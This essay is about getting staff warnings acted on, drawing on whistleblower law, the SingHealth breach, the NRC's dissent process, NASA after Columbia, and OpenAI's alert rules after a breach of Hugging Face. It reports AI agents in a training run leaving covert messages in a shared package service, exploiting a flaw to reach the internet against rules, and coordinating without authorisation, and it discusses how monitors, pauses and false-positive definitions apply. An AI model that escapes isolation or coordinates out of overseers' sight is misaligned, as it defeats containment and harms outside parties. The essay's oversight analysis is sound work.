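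Coxon warned about the direction of the whole industry, a concern almost anyone can follow. A flaw in one company's test environment is harder to explain without revealing confidential details, which could help an attacker. An engineer who publicizes such a flaw also can't take it back if they turn out to have misread the design.

The engineer would have little legal protection for going to the press. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, and OpenAI classes unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. EU law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for example when the employee has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or when the employee reasonably believes the problem presents an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The engineer might qualify on the first ground after the deadlines had passed, but not on the second.

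### What is known about use and outcomes

There is little public evidence on how often AI staff use these routes or what happens to those who do. OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to publishing the number of reports or their results. SB 53 should produce some figures, because it requires California's attorney general to issue an annual summary of reports from covered employees, starting in 2027. Those figures will be anonymous totals and will leave out concerns that stayed inside a company.

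AIWI suggests that raising a concern internally may increase an employee's risk. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That figure alone isn't enough to show a higher risk, because most employees tell someone at work first. If 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers reported internally and 50 went outside, and one in ten in each group suffered retaliation, the internal group would account for 95 of the 100 cases even though both groups faced the same risk.

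The figure shows that reporting internally does not guarantee an engineer's safety. An engineer who reports internally would be wise to keep a dated record of the concern and who received it, since a retaliation claim under SB 53 depends on showing that a protected report contributed to what the company did next.

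## How a team can get its warning acted on

A dated record may help an engineer in a later dispute, but most people who raise a warning would rather have it acted on the first time. Hospitals, nuclear regulators, NASA and now AI companies have adopted or planned practices to make that more likely. There is little evidence that these practices work, and most of it comes from staff surveys and inquiries into failures. It rarely comes from comparing organisations that adopted a practice with others that did not.

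### Triggers that do not wait for proof

SingHealth's incident manager wanted to confirm an attack before he told anyone senior. To leave less to that kind of judgement, the committee of inquiry recommended that incident response plans state more clearly when and how staff report a security incident. This is one of its 16 recommendations, listed in SCL's *Singapore's worst cyber attack* (2019), and MDDI said the government accepted all of them. Operators of Singapore's critical systems must now report incidents to the Cyber Security Agency within set times. The committee also asked for regular exercises with realistic scenarios, which let an organisation find out whether staff recognise an incident they should report.

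A good trigger for reporting is something a junior administrator can see, such as a login that nobody can explain. If staff are told to report "an attack", they may need weeks to conclude that one is happening. Suppose SingHealth's contractor had told its staff to report any unexplained login to a critical system to the incident manager within two hours, and to senior management if it happened again the next day. Administrators saw such activity on 11 June and again on 12 June, so senior managers would have heard about it 15 days before the attackers began copying records.

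Triggers that depend on harm already done come too late, as SolarWinds found with its rule about incidents affecting more than one customer. Early triggers will catch many harmless events, such as forgotten test accounts and mistyped passwords, so reporting has to be quick, and nobody should be penalized for reporting something that turns out to be harmless.

The main argument for written triggers is that people hesitated without them. The inquiry could not test whether SingHealth's staff would have followed one. A written rule is also not enough by itself, since Capita had a one-hour target for responding to serious alerts and missed it for months.

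### Owners, dates and acceptances that expire

A recorded weakness needs one named person who can order the repair, a deadline, and a more senior person who is automatically alerted if the deadline is missed. If the named person decides not to repair the weakness, a signed risk acceptance should describe it plainly enough for an outsider to understand what could go wrong.

Microsoft could have used a form like this for its old signing key. The form could have recorded that a thief who got the key might forge logins to consumer accounts, that the automatic system for replacing such keys was not ready, and that a named vice-president accepted the risk for 90 days. After that, the vice-president would have had to retire the key or sign again.

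An expiry date on a sign-off does little if renewing it takes no work. The US Office of Personnel Management had security authorisations that expired, and in 2015 it extended them all without reassessing the systems. An organisation can guard against this by requiring a fresh assessment and a more senior signature at each renewal, so that a long delay is reviewed by people who are not yet used to it.

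Singapore applied some of this to the SingHealth recommendations. According to MDDI, a lead agency in each critical sector monitors progress and reports to the Cyber Security Agency, and ministerial committees receive regular updates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has a similar rule for repairs that follow an employee's formal objection. The responsible official must set completion dates and tell the employee about any delay, the reason for it and the new date (NRC, 2023). This check takes little effort, because the person who raised a problem is often the first to notice that work on it has stopped.

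These examples show that the practice is feasible. They don't show how many breaches it prevents.

### The nuclear regulator's process for dissent

When an engineer's objection is overruled, the team should record the objection, the reasons for rejecting it, and the new fact that would reopen the decision. For Andrew Harris's objection at Microsoft, that fact could have been someone publishing the technique he had warned about. Someone outside the team that owns the product should review the record.

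The NRC has one of the best-documented systems of this kind. Staff who disagree with a draft can file a non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a differing professional opinion, following the steps in the NRC's 2023 directive.

The employee normally tries informal discussion first. They then submit a written account of the agency's position, their own view, the consequences of not adopting that view, and possible alternatives. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. A programme manager screens the submission and may try to broker a quick agreement.

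If that fails, a panel, usually of three people, reviews the case. One of them normally comes from a list the employee supplies. The chair can't be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss, and as far as possible the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. Before the review begins, the panel and the employee agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a question the employee didn't ask.

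The panel should also disregard the employee's qualifications and possible motives. This rule might have helped IHiS deal with the 2014 loophole in SingHealth's records system.

The senior official who decides the case doesn't have to follow the panel's report, but must give reasons. Employees can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The agency won't consider the same issue from the same person again without "significant new information". Under the 2023 directive, it aimed to decide a case within 135 business days and an appeal within 77, or about ten months in all. Leaders could act sooner on an immediate danger.

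### Does the nuclear process work?

The agency has studied its process many times, with mixed results. In 2000 the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found "long-standing weaknesses" that made the programme less effective.

NRC (2014) was more positive. Staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions in about ten years. The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. But the survey excluded filers who had since left, who may have had the worst experiences. Across the agency, 18% of staff worried that using the process could affect their careers, and another 46% were unsure.

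The results were much worse in a survey the same year of staff who had filed formal objections. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Three-quarters said they received poor performance reviews afterwards, and the inspector general's office substantiated several of those claims.

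The NRC's own study of reprisals, included in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal may stop employees from speaking up, but that the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be widespread. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the agency, read the same study as proof of a "chilled" workplace. He pointed out that only 68% of staff in a 2015 survey said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. The two readings differ partly because, under the agency's definition, there is a chilling effect if people expect reprisal, even if none happens.

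The people who use the process and the people who run it also want different things from it. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, collected more than 400 complaints. Employees who had filed objections mostly doubted that the process worked, while the officials who decided cases mostly complained about the effort it took. The agency's tracking data confirmed that cases were slow.

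None of these studies measured whether dissent led to better decisions. Harrison found that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had no performance measure for their dissent processes beyond staff surveys. Senior people at the NRC largely agreed that they would keep their process even if it never changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal hearing. Harrison also found that FDA officials who reject a recommendation must write a memo explaining why, and that the agency's survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible.

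The most obvious obstacle to copying the process at an AI company is that it is slow, while a test run may last only a few days. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the NRC cut its target time for differing professional opinions in March 2026 from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. It now ranks each case by safety significance, checks whether it has already answered the same point, and frees reviewers from their other work until they finish. Two trial cases, both objections to drafts, took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past.

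The agency says the reviews will be just as thorough, but two cases aren't enough to show that. It made the change partly because of a presidential order and a law meant to make it more efficient, so helping dissenters wasn't its only reason to want faster answers. Freeing reviewers from other work is still the easiest part to copy, because it saves time without shortening the review.

### NASA's independent technical authority

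The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from its fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the possible damage, but managers did not try to get them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the decisions of shuttle managers and engineers "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic". It had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation because the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster had criticised NASA's "silent safety" system for lacking staff, independence and authority.

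The board proposed taking some decisions away from the managers responsible for getting shuttles launched and giving them to an independent technical authority. Under the terms reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards, and only it could grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the programme's costs.

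Under this plan, a manager who was behind schedule for a launch could request a waiver, NASA's version of a risk acceptance, but could not approve it. Microsoft had no such separation when its product team turned Harris down. Keeping managers from deciding what counts as an anomaly is just as useful, because a manager who can call damage normal never has to request a waiver.

NASA appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell as its technical authority on 1 August 2004, while its centres were still working out how to apply the idea. According to SpaceRef, the task group that reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again judged that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. That early judgement was about whether NASA had set up what the board asked for, so it could not show whether the authority would stand up to a determined manager, or for how long.

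### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face breach

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described new rules for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI aims for the monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page the staff on duty at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

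OpenAI listed its remedies under the heading "Changes made", but its wording shows that several were still plans.

| Rule or tool | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notice to staff within 30 minutes | In use, as a goal |
| Round-the-clock page for the most severe alerts | In use |
| Pause after 30 minutes of doubt | In use, as an expectation |
| Automatic stop if nobody answers the page | In development |
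| Tool to halt tests across the company by type | In development |
| Severity levels that trigger escalation | In development |
| List of teams that must respond | Planned |
| Decision rights over pausing, isolating systems, telling outsiders and restarting | Planned |

The company gave no completion dates for the unfinished items, so its August documents don't show whether any of them works now. In its blog post, OpenAI also said it eventually aimed to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

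The pause rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the on-call staff asked, in effect, whether they had enough reason to stop the run, and advised that they did not. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the run going. If every step met its target, a severe alert would pause the run about an hour after the monitors detected the problem, which is soon enough to make a difference even against agents as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face.

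But the rule depends on what "false positive" means. The June responders could have called the alert false because a hacking test naturally involves scanning networks. A stricter definition would count an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or the written plan for the run allowed it. Under that definition, an alert about agents exchanging messages through a package service would not count as a false positive.

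The planned triggers would help here, because OpenAI intends them to cover attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both things the internal team saw in late May would qualify.

The missing decision rights may matter more than the missing triggers, given how soon testing resumed in July. A good restart rule would require both an alignment researcher and a security engineer to confirm in writing that they understood the cause.

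### The late-May observation as a one-page warning

Here is how the internal team could have reported what it saw. The times, recipients and standing rule are invented. The description of events uses only what OpenAI says the team observed, not what investigators learned later.

> To: head of research infrastructure
> Copies: on-call security lead, on-call alignment lead
> Tuesday 26 May, 4 p.m.
>
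> During a training run, an agent used the shared software-package service to exchange messages. We also saw agents reach the internet where we do not allow it. We don't yet know how many agents are involved or whether the two things are connected. At best, a few agents found a quirk in one run. At worst, any agent that can install software can contact other agents and get onto the internet, which would make our isolation unreliable in every run that uses the service, including hacking tests. By 8 p.m. today, we need you to block the service's outgoing connections and hold new hacking tests until someone has searched the service for other messages and found the route to the internet. If this decision isn't yours, please tell us by 5 p.m. whose it is. If nobody answers, the on-call security lead will block the connections at 8 p.m. under the standing rule on failed isolation. Runs that need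 new software will then stop, and restarting them will need written agreement from security and alignment. We would change our view if we saw a record showing that someone approved this access.

The note separates the observation from the guesswork, so a reader who thinks the worst case is far-fetched still has to address the internet access. The request is smaller than a halt to all training, which makes it easier to agree to. The note has one owner, unlike Equifax's email to more than 400 people, but other people are copied on it, which makes it harder for the owner to ignore.

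The default is the hardest part to get right. A research team can't give itself the power to stop other people's work, so the company must agree to the standing rule beforehand. Without that rule, the team could honestly write only whom it will call at 8 p.m.

The search would probably have quickly changed how the owner saw the problem. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving notes in the service since 12 May, when one of them asked others to upload a missing file. By 26 May they had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, relying partly on information from those notes.

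Sending the note might not have prevented the July breach. Some agents reached outside sites on 26 May through a separate web service that OpenAI provided for controlled browsing, and blocking the package service would not have closed that route. The agents also found new flaws after OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July. But the leaders handling the July outage would at least have known about the message board.

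### Too many alarms

The nuclear regulator's experience gives some reassurance to managers who worry that people will report everything if reporting is easy. Any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, and the agency makes thousands of decisions a year, yet Nuclear News put the number of formal objections of both types at about ten a year or fewer. Informal discussion settles most disagreements, but the number may also be low partly because the process is laborious and some staff are afraid of it.

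Such inhibitions don't limit automated monitors, which could page people far more often. Suppose monitors send 20 severe alerts a month, only one of them real, and two responders spend half an hour on each, for a total of 20 staff hours. If the responders can rule out 15 of the 19 false alarms in the time allowed, they will pause four runs unnecessarily. At four hours per pause and about $4,200 an hour, those pauses cost about $67,000 a month. Responding to the one real alert would cover that cost if it had a 0.4% chance of preventing $20 million of harm. These figures are invented, but they suggest that money is not the main problem with a moderate number of false alarms.

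The greater danger is that responders get used to alerts, as analysts in busy security operations centres do. It is better to review a month of alerts and then openly change a noisy trigger than to leave each tired responder to decide privately which alerts to ignore.

The response can also vary with the stakes. The NRC's senior managers agreed in 2018 that they should spend less effort on minor objections rather than make objections harder to file. An AI company could similarly accept every report but reserve automatic pauses for a short list of serious signs, such as prohibited internet access.

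### The cost of pausing in a race

A company that stops for every doubtful alert may fall behind one that doesn't. This is a strong objection to pausing because most pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary, and the company that pauses is set back while outsiders get much of the benefit.

But ignoring a warning can lead to a much longer pause. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A few hours spent searching the package service in May would have been trivial by comparison, although a fair comparison would also count all the other searches that would have found nothing.

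Pauses are less disruptive when they block only one service or halt one kind of test, because the rest of a company's research can continue. OpenAI's planned tool for stopping tests by type would make this easier. Faster investigation also reduces disruption, which is a reason to release reviewers from their normal work, as the NRC now does.

A pause also needs a clear task and an end. After discovering the SingHealth attack, Singapore's government stopped introducing new computer systems from 20 July to 3 August 2018. According to MDDI, officials used the two weeks to check whether the same attacker had breached other government systems and to add security measures to critical ones.

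None of this removes the competitive pressure. A company can make caution less burdensome for itself, but it can't require its rivals to be as cautious.

### Executives who are determined to proceed

Procedures can't stop a leader who has the authority to go ahead and is determined to do so. The nuclear regulator's panels only advise, and NASA's leaders could still overrule their experts after the Columbia accident. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recorded objections to launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that does not prove he judged the risk correctly.

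Still, that disagreement was very different from the one before Columbia was lost, because the objections reached the top, the person who overruled them knew what they were, and he gave a reason others could examine. An executive may choose differently when silence no longer counts as permission and a signature is required.

A recorded dissent would have required the OpenAI executives who answered the two employees' email about monitoring to state which models would run unmonitored, for how long, and what would make them reconsider. An obvious condition to include would have been agents reaching the internet against the rules. The employees could then have come back with a new fact that the executives had already agreed was important.

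Executives can also weaken a procedure by appointing a compliant reviewer, renewing every exemption or rewriting the rules. The Columbia board tried to guard against this by giving the technical authority its own money. An AI company could send every overruled safety objection to a board committee automatically, so that the executive who overruled it does not decide whether the directors hear about it. If the directors agree with the executive, the staff have to go to a regulator or the courts, and the law protects them only in some circumstances.
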